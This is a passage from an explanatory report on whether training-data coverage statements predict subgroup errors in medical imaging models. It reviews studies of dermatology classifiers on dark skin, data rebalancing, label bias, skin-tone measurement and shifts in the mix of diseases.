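and that two final layers come from training sets that differ only in their allocations. If Acc′ and Acc″ are the overall balanced accuracies of the two resulting models, and Acc′(a) and Acc″(a) are their balanced accuracies on subgroup a, then

|Acc′(a) − Acc″(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc′ − Acc″|

If the model can barely distinguish the subgroups within each class, changing their shares of the training data can't change accuracy for one subgroup by much more than it changes overall accuracy.

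Within a class, the overall distribution of Z is a mixture of the two subgroups' distributions, so each subgroup's distribution is within ε of the mixture. Each model's accuracy on a subgroup is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy, so the two models' accuracies on that subgroup can differ by at most 2ε plus the difference between their overall accuracies. If ε is 0.01 and the overall accuracies differ by 0.002, accuracy on either subgroup can change by at most 0.022.

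The theorem guarantees low sensitivity to allocation when separation is low, but it doesn't guarantee that allocation matters when separation is high. The bound is also too loose to be much help to a hospital, since a value of 0.25 allows accuracy to change by as much as 25 points. In the experiments, the bound was between 0 and 0.25 for most subgroups and over 0.5 for skin lesions, while the largest slope in balanced accuracy from retraining only the final layer was 0.02.

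The practical case for the hypothesis therefore rests on correlations. In all three real datasets, attributes that were more separated in the starting model were also more sensitive to allocation. The pattern held when Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model or trained it from scratch, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93 and effects up to ten times as large. But each correlation covers only about five to ten attributes, and 0.33 is weak.

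Alloula and colleagues also tried to test for cause and effect by penalising separation while training the starting X-ray model. Separation fell by about 13%, and the average accuracy slope for five attributes fell from 0.010 to zero. But overall accuracy also dropped, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so it's hard to tell whether the model became less sensitive because its representations overlapped more or because it was less accurate overall. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

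A more realistic test used CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two radiology foundation models (general models that other developers adapt to particular tasks), both trained on over a million images. Subgroups defined by X-ray view or procedure were the most separated, followed by those defined by age, ethnicity and sex, so the hypothesis implied that balancing the fine-tuning data by imaging attributes would help most. Balancing by view or procedure did raise average subgroup accuracy by about three percentage points in both models, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. Correlations between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.95.

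A brain imaging model gives some indirect support. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that performance was broadly consistent across age, sex and race, and that the main gaps were between makes of scanner on two types of MRI scan. Most of the original training data came from Siemens scanners. Documenting the mix of scanners would have given a useful warning, whereas a breakdown of patient demographics would have raised concerns that mostly didn't materialise. Nobody retrained the model with a different mix of scanners, however, so the cause of the gaps remains uncertain.

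The hypothesis has been tested only on tasks with two possible answers and on data divided into two subgroups. Some of these divisions are very coarse, so a model may be insensitive to the balance of white and non-white patients and still need more data from one ethnic group within the non-white category. Most of the experiments involved fine-tuning an existing model, and the effects were often modest. Estimates of separation are also unreliable for small samples. The smallest skin lesion subgroup had only 60 images, and even random splits of that dataset appeared to be well separated.

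The main difficulty for someone reading a datasheet is that separation depends on the model as well as the data, so the dataset's makers can't report it for models that don't exist yet.

### When rebalancing helps

Other experiments have found clear benefits from changing the mix. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested this on four standard benchmarks, defining each group by a combination of class and attribute. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the four groups are blond women, blond men, other women and other men. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst-performing group averaged 73.5% over the four benchmarks. Giving every group equal weight raised the average to 78.4%, and discarding data until all groups were the same size raised it to 78.8%.

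Men make up 42% of the CelebA training photographs, so a coverage statement by sex would raise no concern, but only 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs (0.9%) show blond men. About 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men, so a classifier can do well on most photographs by using signs of a person's sex as evidence of hair colour. This shortcut, a pattern that usually goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with it, fails for blond men.

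Cutting every group to 1,387 photographs discarded about 97% of the data, but accuracy on the worst group rose from 79.7% to 85.6%. The formula from Rolf and colleagues can't explain this, because it predicts a larger error when the number of blond men stays the same and the total falls. Accuracy probably rose because sex no longer predicted hair colour in the reduced set, so the shortcut stopped working during training. The combination of sex and hair colour mattered, and a table that counts only men and women doesn't include it.

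Balancing training data by the wrong attribute can make a model less accurate. When Idrissi and colleagues discarded data to equalise only the sizes of the classes, such as blond and not blond, average accuracy for the worst group fell to 69.6%, lower than with ordinary training.

Demographic balance by itself can also help. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), a study of detectors for fake videos of people talking, compared two training sets of 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos each. The sets matched in the number of people shown and the software used to make the fakes, and differed only in demographics. Detectors trained on the balanced set were consistently more accurate, with smaller gaps between groups, than those trained on the other set, in which 65% of the people were male and 11% were Black.

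In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. They trained over 150 models, each on a billion picture-caption pairs, some with the original data and some with data balanced by perceived gender and occupation. Balancing made the models less likely to choose "man" over "woman" when a picture gave no evidence of either, and less likely to link occupations with one gender. It tended to improve classification but worsen searches that match pictures with text. The researchers conclude that balancing helps but isn't enough to make the models behave fairly in later uses. They measured stereotyped associations rather than error rates for men and women, so their results are only indirect evidence about subgroup failure.

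They also found that the order of the data matters. The last 10% of training heavily influenced the tendency to choose "man" by default, regardless of what came before. A document that gives one percentage for the whole training run wouldn't distinguish a model trained on the balanced data last from one trained on it first.

Despite these benefits, an unequal split can work just as well. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, trained models on 343 mixes for each of four image and text datasets. As with CelebA, each dataset had four groups defined by class and attribute. Many unequal mixes matched the equal one, and some beat it. In their mathematical model, an equal mix gave 92.1% average accuracy across the groups, and a tenth of all the mixes gave at least 91.8%. Marking a model down for every departure from an equal split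 would therefore raise many false alarms.

### Failures in well-covered subgroups

A subgroup's allocation is a count of its examples. It doesn't show whether the labels are right, how hard the cases are, how often the outcome occurs in the subgroup, or which shortcuts a model could learn from the data. It also doesn't show how varied the examples are, such as the number of speakers in a speech dataset or the mix of diseases in a set of skin photographs. Any of these can cause a model to fail for a subgroup with plenty of data.

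Wrong labels can lower a model's performance even on the largest subgroup. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. Hologic scanners produced 89.0% of the images, GE scanners 8.3% and Fujifilm scanners 2.7%. With the original labels, the model found 91.5% of the dense cases on Hologic images and 92.3% on Fujifilm images, so Fujifilm's small share of the images did no visible harm.

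They then simulated biased labelling. For one brand at a time, they relabelled the images of 30% of the patients in the second-densest category as not dense. When the errors affected Fujifilm, detection on its images fell to 75.0% and hardly changed for the other brands. When the errors affected Hologic, the result depended on the data the researchers used to set the model's cut-off. With correctly labelled data, detection on Hologic images was still 89.8%. With data that contained the same labelling errors, it fell to 51.8%. That was far below the other two brands, although a reader of the coverage figures would have expected Hologic to be the safest of the three.

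Some subgroups are harder for a model even with equal data and good labels. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) trained a model to outline breast tumours on MRI scans, using 349 patients from each of three age groups. They scored each outline by its overlap with one drawn by radiologists, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The average score was 0.730 for women aged 40 or under and 0.770 for women aged 55 or over. Giving each age group the same numbers of easy and hard cases only narrowed the gap from 0.040 to 0.036.

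Tumours in the younger women were 66% larger on average and varied more in size, so hard cases in younger patients may differ in kind from those in older patients. Training on outlines drawn by software instead of radiologists widened the gap between the age groups to 0.066. The age groups were the same size throughout, so a coverage statement would have been identical for all the models.

Differences in how often an outcome occurs are another cause. In the intensive care data, Tan and colleagues found that accuracy for a subgroup was closely related to the gap between how often the model predicted the outcome and how often it occurred in that subgroup. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since a model that predicts death for 10% of a subgroup when 20% die must be wrong about at least 10% of the subgroup. But the gap is still useful for choosing data, because adding a hospital with very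 different outcome rates can widen it, even when the hospital supplies many patients from the subgroup.

Shortcuts often come from equipment. In the X-ray data that Alloula and colleagues used, portable and fixed scanners were both well represented, with roughly half of the images each, but 35% of the portable images showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 11% of the fixed ones. Hospitals tend to use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move. A model could therefore improve its score by recognising the scanner instead of the fluid, and it would raise false alarms in a clinic that uses portable scanners for everyone.

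Differences in hospitals and equipment can also look like demographic differences. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026), a comparison of 133 disease classifiers, notes that when a test set combines several hospitals, a difference between groups of patients may be a difference between hospitals. Suppose one hospital treats most of the Black patients in a dataset and also has the oldest scanners. The model may do worse on Black patients because of the scanners, and adding Black patients from better-equipped hospitals to the training data might then do little for patients at the hospital with the old scanners.

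## Does the share of dark skin in a dermatology dataset predict errors on dark skin?

Dermatology is probably the field where people most readily assume that a dataset's documented coverage predicts a model's errors. Public archives of skin images mostly show light skin. Disease can also look different on dark skin, where redness often appears purple, brown or grey (*CAMEO*, 2026). Models were less accurate on dark skin in several tests, but there is much less evidence that the share of dark skin in the training data predicts the size of the gap, or even which group will fare worse.

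### Tests that found a gap

Most of these tests use Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale of how skin reacts to the sun. It runs from type I, very light skin that always burns, to type VI, very dark skin that never burns.

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) labelled 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions from two online atlases by skin type. Their dataset, Fitzpatrick 17k, has 7,755 images of types I and II and 2,168 of types V and VI. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on two neighbouring skin types and tested it on the other four. The table gives the percentage of conditions it identified correctly. Guessing would score 0.9%.

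| Trained on | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types I–II | – | – | 15.9 | 14.2 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| Types III–IV | 10.0 | 13.0 | – | – | 21.1 | 12.1 |
| Types V–VI | 4.4 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 12.9 | – | – |

In each row, accuracy was higher on the skin types next to those in the training data than on types further away. (The rows can't be compared with one another because the training sets differed in size.) This pattern is good evidence that skin tone affects what a classifier learns. But the classifier had seen no images of the types it was tested on, whereas most datasets contain some dark skin, so these results don't show how a small share affects errors.

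*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022) is the best-known test of existing systems. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs from Stanford clinics, all with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. They matched patients of skin types V and VI with patients of types I and II as closely as they could by diagnosis, age, sex and date of the photograph.

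They tested how well three systems could tell cancers from harmless lesions. ModelDerm was available online, and DeepDerm was their own reconstruction of a well-known classifier from 2017. They trained the third on HAM10000, a public set of 10,015 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. The table gives AUROC.

| System | Original test data | DDI, types I–II | DDI, types V–VI |
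|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 classifier | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

ModelDerm, DeepDerm and the HAM10000 classifier all did worse on dark skin than on light skin, and DeepDerm did no better than guessing on dark skin. With cut-offs carried over from earlier data, ModelDerm detected 41% of cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin, while DeepDerm detected 69% on light skin and 23% on dark skin. The HAM10000 classifier classified most lesions as harmless regardless of skin type.

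The systems also did badly on light skin. Every system's performance fell more between its original test data and the light-skin images in DDI than between DDI's light-skin and dark-skin images. DDI is a hard test because it includes uncommon diseases and harmless lesions that looked suspicious enough to biopsy. Even so, anyone who had relied on these systems for light-skinned patients because the training data covered light skin well would have been badly misled.

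Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned the two systems whose internals they could access. AUROC on DDI rose for both light and dark skin, to 0.72 and 0.74 for DeepDerm and to 0.74 and 0.77 for the HAM10000 classifier, so the gap disappeared. The new training images came from the same clinics as the test images, with similar cameras and lesions, which probably explains part of the gain.

The systems in these two studies date from 2020 or earlier, and few people would choose them today. Later work suggests that the gap persists, though it may be smaller. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) reviewed 18 studies published between 2020 and 2025. The six that reported results by skin tone had a pooled AUROC of 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI.

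A 0.07 difference across several systems is better evidence of a gap than any single test. Tjiu and Lu attribute the gap to training data dominated by light skin, but they did not extract the share of dark skin in each system's training data from the studies, so their analysis can't show whether systems with more dark skin in training had smaller gaps. The setting mattered about as much as skin tone, with an AUROC of 0.90 in specialist clinics and 0.81 for smartphone use.

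*Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (Nijjer, Bui and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for SkinGPT-4, a model that writes descriptions and diagnoses from skin photographs. Dermatologists judged its answers on 300 cases, and the share of correct diagnoses was 10 percentage points lower for the darkest skin than for the lightest. This is the expected direction, since the model's training images were mostly of light skin.

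Phone apps already sell skin diagnosis for a few dollars a week. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) tested three of these apps and ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, a 2024 model) on 102 DDI photographs. There were 34 photographs from each of three skin-tone groups, and half of the 102 showed cancers. The table pools results from all four products.

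| | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 25.0% | 22.1% | 18.4% |
| Cancers detected | 42.7% | 55.9% | 41.2% |

Diagnoses got steadily worse from light to dark skin, but correct answers fell only from 34 in the lightest group to 25 in the darkest, out of 136 each. That is a drop of about 7 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. The true uncertainty is larger because all four products judged the same photographs. Cancer detection did not fall steadily as skin got darker, and its variation was not statistically significant (p = 0.167).

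The products also missed more than half of the cancers on light skin, which is the more obvious problem. Although people use these products, the test used stored clinic photographs, so it is benchmark evidence and not a record of harm to users. Shah and Agarwal do not report the share of dark skin in the training data for any of the four products, and say only that such apps have mostly been trained on images with little variety in skin tone.

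### Tests of the share itself

Groh and colleagues also trained their classifier on images of all skin types and found no systematic pattern in its accuracy across skin types. The table shows its accuracy in two of their tests alongside each skin type's approximate share of the whole dataset. One test used about a fifth of the images, chosen at random. The other used 348 images that a dermatologist had judged clearly typical of the labelled condition.

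| Skin type | Share of images | Accuracy, random images | Accuracy, checked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 18% | 15.8% | 15.1% |
| II | 29% | 16.9% | 23.9% |
| III | 20% | 22.2% | 27.9% |
| IV | 17% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| V | 9% | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| VI | 4% | 15.5% | 28.2% |

Type V had the second-smallest share and the highest accuracy in both tests. The rank correlation between share and accuracy is about 0.03 for the random images and −0.66 for the checked ones, where 1 would mean that the six types rank in the same order on both measures and −1 that the orders are opposite. Six points can't establish a negative relationship, but forecasts of accuracy based on the shares would have been no better than chance on one test and worse than chance on the other. The skin conditions also differ between skin types (25 of the 114 have no type VI image), which may have hidden an effect of skin tone.

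An older study, *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets*, points the same way. Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues (2019) had no skin type labels, so they computed the individual typology angle (ITA), which is higher for lighter skin, from the pixels of each image. Both of their datasets had few images of dark skin. They trained a classifier on each dataset and fitted a line relating accuracy to ITA.

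For the HAM10000 images, the slope of accuracy against skin tone was zero, with a 95% interval of −0.001 to 0.001 per degree. For 4,467 ordinary photographs of 136 conditions, it was −0.002, with an interval of −0.003 to −0.001. Kinyanjui and colleagues describe both results as showing no trend. The second slope is small, but its interval excludes zero. At that slope, accuracy was about eight percentage points higher on skin 40 degrees darker, the opposite of what the shares of dark skin in the data would suggest.

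The study that most directly links accuracy to how common a skin tone is in the training data reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) trained three classifiers on HAM10000 and sorted the images into bins by how far each image's mix of skin colours was from the typical mix. They report consistent correlations between accuracy in each bin and its number of training images for most of the 11 definitions of distance they tried.

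The correlations look less consistent when listed together. Before any attempt to correct the bias, they ranged from −0.74 to 0.95, and 12 of the 33 were negative. One definition of distance gave 0.95 for one classifier and −0.74 for another trained on the same images. A few definitions gave strong positive correlations for two of the three classifiers, so there may be a real effect, but whether it appeared depended heavily on the choice of measure and model.

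Their results by skin type are easier to read. Accuracy was about 84% on type I, by far the largest group with 1,585 of the 1,980 images in the table. The classifiers did better on the four rarer types II to V, with accuracies from 88% to 100%, although type V had only 12 images. Type VI had four images, too few to estimate accuracy reliably. Two classifiers got one of them right (25%) and the third got two right (50%).

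In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, Aggarwal (2021) tested whether a performance gap remains when light and dark skin have equal numbers of training images. One model was trained on 150 images of light skin (types I to III) and another on 150 images of dark skin (types IV and V). Each model then classified 30 new images from its own group as melanoma or basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. The light-skin model did better on every measure, and Aggarwal concluded that equal performance would require more training images of dark skin than of light skin.

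The conclusion may be right, but this experiment can't support it. The reported rates amount to 17 correct answers out of 30 for light skin and 15 out of 30 for dark skin, a difference of two images. Random guessing would get 15 right on average, so neither model had clearly learned the task. The AUROC figures for dark skin are also inconsistent. The text gives an average of 0.50, but the table gives 0.57 and 0.53 for the two cancers.

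*Skin Cancer Machine Learning Model Tone Bias* (2024) compares a model trained on 3,623 images, of which 16.7% showed dark skin, with one trained on a balanced sample of about 500. The first model labelled 27.5% of light-skin images and 15.9% of dark-skin images as malignant. The second labelled 50.0% of light-skin images and 34.2% of dark-skin images as malignant, so balancing didn't remove the difference. However, these rates don't measure accuracy. Skin cancer is less common in people with dark skin, so even a perfect model could label a smaller share of their images as malignant.

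The most informative experiment with equal numbers of images is in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* by Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), who combined suitable images from DDI and Fitzpatrick 17k. They trained each classifier on 165 images, either all from one skin-tone group or split equally among all three, and tested it on 50 images per group. They repeated this 20 times with different data splits. The table gives the average AUROC for telling malignant from benign lesions.

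| Training images | Tested on I–II | Tested on III–IV | Tested on V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types I–II only | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Types III–IV only | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Types V–VI only | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Equal mix | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Each column shows that training on a group's own images helps. AUROC for light skin was 0.79 with no light-skin images in training and 0.87 with only light-skin images, and the best result for dark skin also came from training that included it. But the results within rows don't fit the usual forecast that a classifier does worse on groups with smaller shares. With equal shares, the classifier was best on dark skin and worst on light, and with only light skin in training, it did about as well on dark skin as on light. The researchers had kept only certain diagnoses, so the dark-skin lesions in this sample may have been easier to classify, which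 a reader could not have learned from the shares.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, also found that the direction of the skin-tone gap varied. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of four image models, using part of DDI, and tested it on the rest. Balanced accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst skin-tone groups. It was lowest on the lightest group for a model previously trained on HAM10000 and a similar archive, and on the darkest group for a general-purpose image model. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, so the directions are uncertain, but they agree with the earlier result that a HAM10000 classifier no longer performed better on light skin after training on DDI.

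Research on sex and age can use much larger samples. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) drew on 35,884 skin lesions to build training sets with different proportions of each sex and age group. Performance gaps between men and women came mainly from the proportions in the training data, while the classifiers did best on younger patients whatever the proportions. Shah and colleagues had only 216 usable images of skin types V and VI, too few to tell whether skin tone follows the pattern for sex or the one for age.

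### Measuring skin tone

All of these results depend on a person or program assigning a skin tone to each image. The usual scale, Fitzpatrick type, is not well suited to this. Shah and colleagues point out that it describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, not its colour. A person's type stays the same for life, even though time in the sun can darken their skin. The original scale had no categories for dark skin, and critics say the current one still divides light skin more finely than dark.

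A photograph doesn't show whether someone burns, so people who label photographs have to guess the Fitzpatrick type from skin colour. For Fitzpatrick 17k, between two and five paid annotators rated each image. Groh and colleagues compared ratings of this kind with a dermatologist's on 312 images. The annotators chose the same type about a third of the time and came within one step about 78% of the time. The DDI team could also use notes from the patient's visit, and the type in the notes differed from the reviewing dermatologists' in less than 1% of cases. The share of dark skin reported for DDI is therefore much more reliable than the one for Fitzpatrick 17k, although both would look the same in a datasheet.

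Computing skin tone avoids human raters but creates other problems. The formula for the angle is

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

where L is the average lightness of the healthy skin in the image and b is how yellow it is. Suppose L is 70 and b is 15. The angle is 53°, which counts as type II under the cut-offs that Groh and colleagues adapted from Kinyanjui and colleagues. If a shadow lowers L to 55 and b stays the same, the angle falls to 18° and the same patient becomes type V. Groh and colleagues also tried cut-offs fitted to their own data, which would make the shadowed image type III. Depending on the cut-offs and on how they isolated the skin, the computed type came within one step of the human label for between 46% and 70% of images.

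Different teams can describe the same dataset very differently. Kinyanjui and colleagues put most of the HAM10000 images between 34.5° and 48°, which they class as light to intermediate. Paxton and colleagues put 80% of the images they measured from the same collection above 55°, in the lightest category. Some of their angles were over 90°, which happens only when the skin looks more blue than yellow, probably because of lighting or image processing. They warn that earlier adjustments to brightness and hue may have distorted the skin tones. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) reports large disagreements of this kind between methods and shows that the choice of method affects the outcome of a fairness analysis of the same model.

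Errors in skin-tone labels can also hide a real gap in accuracy. Suppose 5% of the images in a test set show dark skin. Raters label a fifth of these as lighter and 10% of the other images as dark. The dark label then covers 13.5% of the images, but only about 30% of those show dark skin. If a classifier is right on 80% of light-skin images and 60% of dark-skin ones, the measured gap is about 6 percentage points instead of 20, assuming the raters' mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. A datasheet based on these labels would also report nearly three times the true share of dark skin. Such errors could explain why some studies found no relationship, especially those that used computed skin tones.

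Shah and colleagues suggest using another scale, such as the Monk scale, which sorts skin by colour into ten shades. That would avoid confusing skin colour with how easily skin burns, and would give dark skin more categories. Raters would still have to allow for lighting, and each category would have fewer images.

The number of skin-type categories can matter for training as well as for testing. Shah and colleagues merged types I–II and III–IV into one group and trained a classifier on 165 images from it. Compared with classifiers trained on the separate groups, AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.84 on types I–II and from 0.89 to 0.86 on types III–IV, though only the first fall was statistically significant. They take this as evidence that coarse labels can harm performance. But the merged training set was no larger than the separate ones, so it had fewer images of each original group, which could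 explain the falls. They didn't test labels finer than their three original groups. Coarse labels can also hide gaps in a dataset, since one described as "30% types IV to VI" could include almost nobody of type VI.

### From a share to a forecast

Several systems have been less accurate on dark skin, and adding images of dark skin has narrowed the gap in some tests. This evidence doesn't establish that the share of dark skin in a dataset indicates the size and direction of a particular model's gap, which is what someone with only a datasheet would need. A coverage statement gives the share but not how much accuracy depends on it, and in the experiment by Shah and colleagues that dependence differed between groups. Going from a one-third share to all of the data raised AUROC by 0.04 for light skin but made no difference for dark skin.

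Dermatologists also do worse on photographs of dark skin, so an informed reader could guess that every system will, without seeing its documentation. When three dermatologists judged the DDI images, they identified 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin by majority vote. To improve on that guess, the documentation would have to show which systems have a large gap and which have a small one.

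One small piece of evidence suggests that training data documentation might predict errors on dark skin. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou et al., 2021), an earlier paper on DDI, repeated the comparison on common diseases only. The gap persisted for DeepDerm (0.64 on light skin and 0.55 on dark) and the HAM10000 classifier (0.75 and 0.63), both trained mostly on white patients. It disappeared for ModelDerm (0.68 and 0.70), which was trained on a mix of white and Asian patients. A reader of the documentation would have predicted this pattern, but it rests on three systems, and the 95% interval for ModelDerm on dark skin runs from 0.57 to 0.82. ModelDerm's training data presumably also included few people with skin types V and VI, so documentation giving only the share of dark skin might not have distinguished it from the other two.

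## Do dermatology models fail in new clinics because of skin tone or unfamiliar diseases?

The systems tested on DDI lost more accuracy between their original test data and DDI's light-skin images than between DDI's light-skin and dark-skin images, so skin tone can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is a difference in condition distribution, meaning how common each disease is in a dataset or clinic. A model trained mostly on moles and skin cancers may do badly in a general practice where many patients have eczema, warts or fungal infections.

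An unfamiliar mix can cause errors in two ways. If a disease is absent from the training data, the model usually gives the patient some other diagnosis. If a disease is present but rare, the model tends to rank it too low. By Bayes' rule,

P(disease | image) ∝ P(image | disease) × P(disease)

and the model picks up the last term from its training data. Suppose a rash looks equally like eczema and ringworm, and the training set has nine cases of eczema for each case of ringworm. The model will put the chance of eczema at 90%. In a clinic where the two are equally common, the right figure is 50%, but the model will still rank eczema first for every such patient.

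### The Stanford test

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test of this explanation in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*. Their model, built at Google, takes up to six photographs and 25 facts about the patient and ranks 419 possible conditions. They trained it on 41,290 cases covering 204 conditions. They then tested it on stored cases from 22 San Francisco Bay Area clinics, mostly in primary care, that had sent photographs to Stanford dermatologists for advice. Clinicians took the photographs for 1,681 patients, and another 569 patients took their own.

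Three dermatologists reviewed each case to provide a reference diagnosis. The researchers counted the model as correct if this diagnosis was among its first three suggestions, a measure called top-3 accuracy. On cases held back from its original data, the model scored 82.6%. On the Stanford cases, it scored 73.6% with clinicians' photographs and 70.7% with patients' photographs.

In the researchers' regression, errors were associated with disease category but not with age, sex or skin type. The model was more accurate on tumours and inflammatory conditions. Both categories included diseases that were much more common in its original data than at Stanford, while skin infections such as ringworm and shingles were more common at Stanford than in the original data. Errors were also more likely when the three dermatologists disagreed, and when a photograph contained a lot of clothing or background.

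Next, they drew 500 cases of each kind from the Stanford data so that the disease mix matched that of the model's original data. The table shows top-3 accuracy before and after this resampling for the model and for the Stanford dermatologists who had handled the cases.

| | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Model, all cases | 73.6% | 70.7% |
| Model, original disease mix | 83.6% | 79.1% |
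| Dermatologists, all cases | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| Dermatologists, original disease mix | 77.3% | 88.9% |

The model's accuracy rose by 10.0 and 8.4 points, while the dermatologists' hardly changed. The resampled cases were therefore easier for this model in particular, rather than easier to diagnose in general.

When Rikhye and colleagues resampled in the other direction, giving the held-back cases the Stanford mix, accuracy fell less, from 82.6% to 78.9%. The disease mix explains about 40% of the loss on clinicians' photographs by this estimate and all of it by the first. For patients' photographs, the shares are about 30% and 70%. The margins of error are several points wide, so the true shares could be anywhere between the two estimates.

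Attempts to repair the model are further evidence that the disease mix matters. Adjusting its scores to match the mix of diseases at Stanford, without retraining, raised accuracy by about 4 points on photographs taken by clinicians and 8 points on those taken by patients. This suggests that the model had often recognised the right disease but ranked it too low.

The researchers also retrained the model with some Stanford cases added. When the added cases were chosen at random, accuracy on clinicians' photographs was 74.2%, barely above the original model's 72.6% on the same test cases. When they were chosen to favour diseases that were less common in the original data, accuracy was 83.7%. Both sets of added cases came from the same clinics, so familiarity with Stanford's patients and cameras can't explain the difference. On patients' photographs, accuracy was 80.2% with cases chosen by disease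 and 77.1% with cases chosen at random, a difference within the margin of error.

### The finding on skin tone

The evidence that skin tone made no difference is much weaker. Only 63 patients had a recorded skin type of V or VI, about 4% of those with any type recorded, and another 536 had no type recorded. For a group of 63, an accuracy of 72% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point gap in accuracy.

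The reference diagnoses may also hide the model's errors on dark skin. The three dermatologists worked from photographs and medical histories, not biopsies, and dermatologists are less accurate on photographs of dark skin. If they and the model made the same wrong diagnosis, the study counted the model as correct.

Google funded the study, and its employees worked with Stanford researchers on the design, analysis and writing. A company has more interest in finding that its model works equally well on all skin tones than in reporting that accuracy fell by 9 to 12 points in new clinics, though the paper reports that drop plainly. The result on disease mix is also better supported, because the researchers changed the mix and saw accuracy change with it, but ran no comparable test for skin tone.

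### A larger change of diseases

Kunwor and colleagues aimed to extend this finding with public data and a more extreme change of diseases. They used the same four image models as in their skin-tone test on DDI, where the gaps had no consistent direction. The cancer baseline was trained to sort images from HAM10000 and a similar archive, ISIC 2019, into eight kinds of lesion. DermLIP and MONET were trained on skin images paired with text, and DINOv3 on ordinary pictures of all kinds.

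As with DDI, the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of each model. They did this first for the eight familiar kinds of lesion, then for the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN), a set of 6,517 photographs that mostly show conditions other than tumours. For SCIN, the classifier chose among seven broad categories, such as inflammatory, infectious and pigmentary. The table shows balanced accuracy.

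| Model | Familiar lesions | SCIN | Fall | Skin-tone gap on DDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer baseline | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that the change of diseases matters more than skin tone for all four models. Their results clearly support this for the cancer baseline, which did only slightly better on SCIN than guessing (0.14). But the two effects are nearly equal for DermLIP, and for DINOv3 the skin-tone gap is larger than the drop in performance from the change of diseases.

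A low score on unfamiliar diseases might mean only that the baseline had no labels for them. The researchers therefore added a check that doesn't involve training a classifier. For each image, they found the ten others with the most similar representations and calculated the fraction that showed the same category of disease. From the average of these fractions (the purity), they subtracted the value expected by chance:

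lift = purity − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of images in category i. Suppose there are two equally common categories, so that chance gives 0.5. If seven of every ten neighbours match on average, the lift is 0.2.

The cancer baseline had a lift of 0.42 on familiar lesions, the highest of the four models, but only 0.06 on SCIN. DermLIP had a lift of 0.23 on SCIN, DINOv3 0.16 and MONET 0.14. The baseline's representations therefore contained little information for separating the new diseases, and adding labels for them would not have fixed that. In another test with ten labelled examples per category, balanced accuracy was 0.41 for DermLIP and 0.19 for the baseline.

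### Problems with the comparison

The skin-tone gaps come from a task with two possible answers, malignant or benign, while the SCIN task has seven and the familiar one eight. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50 with two classes but only 0.14 with seven, so equal differences on these tasks don't mean the same thing. Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for this. One correction for k classes is

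(balanced accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

which makes guessing 0 and perfect performance 1. Applied to their results, it gives the following.

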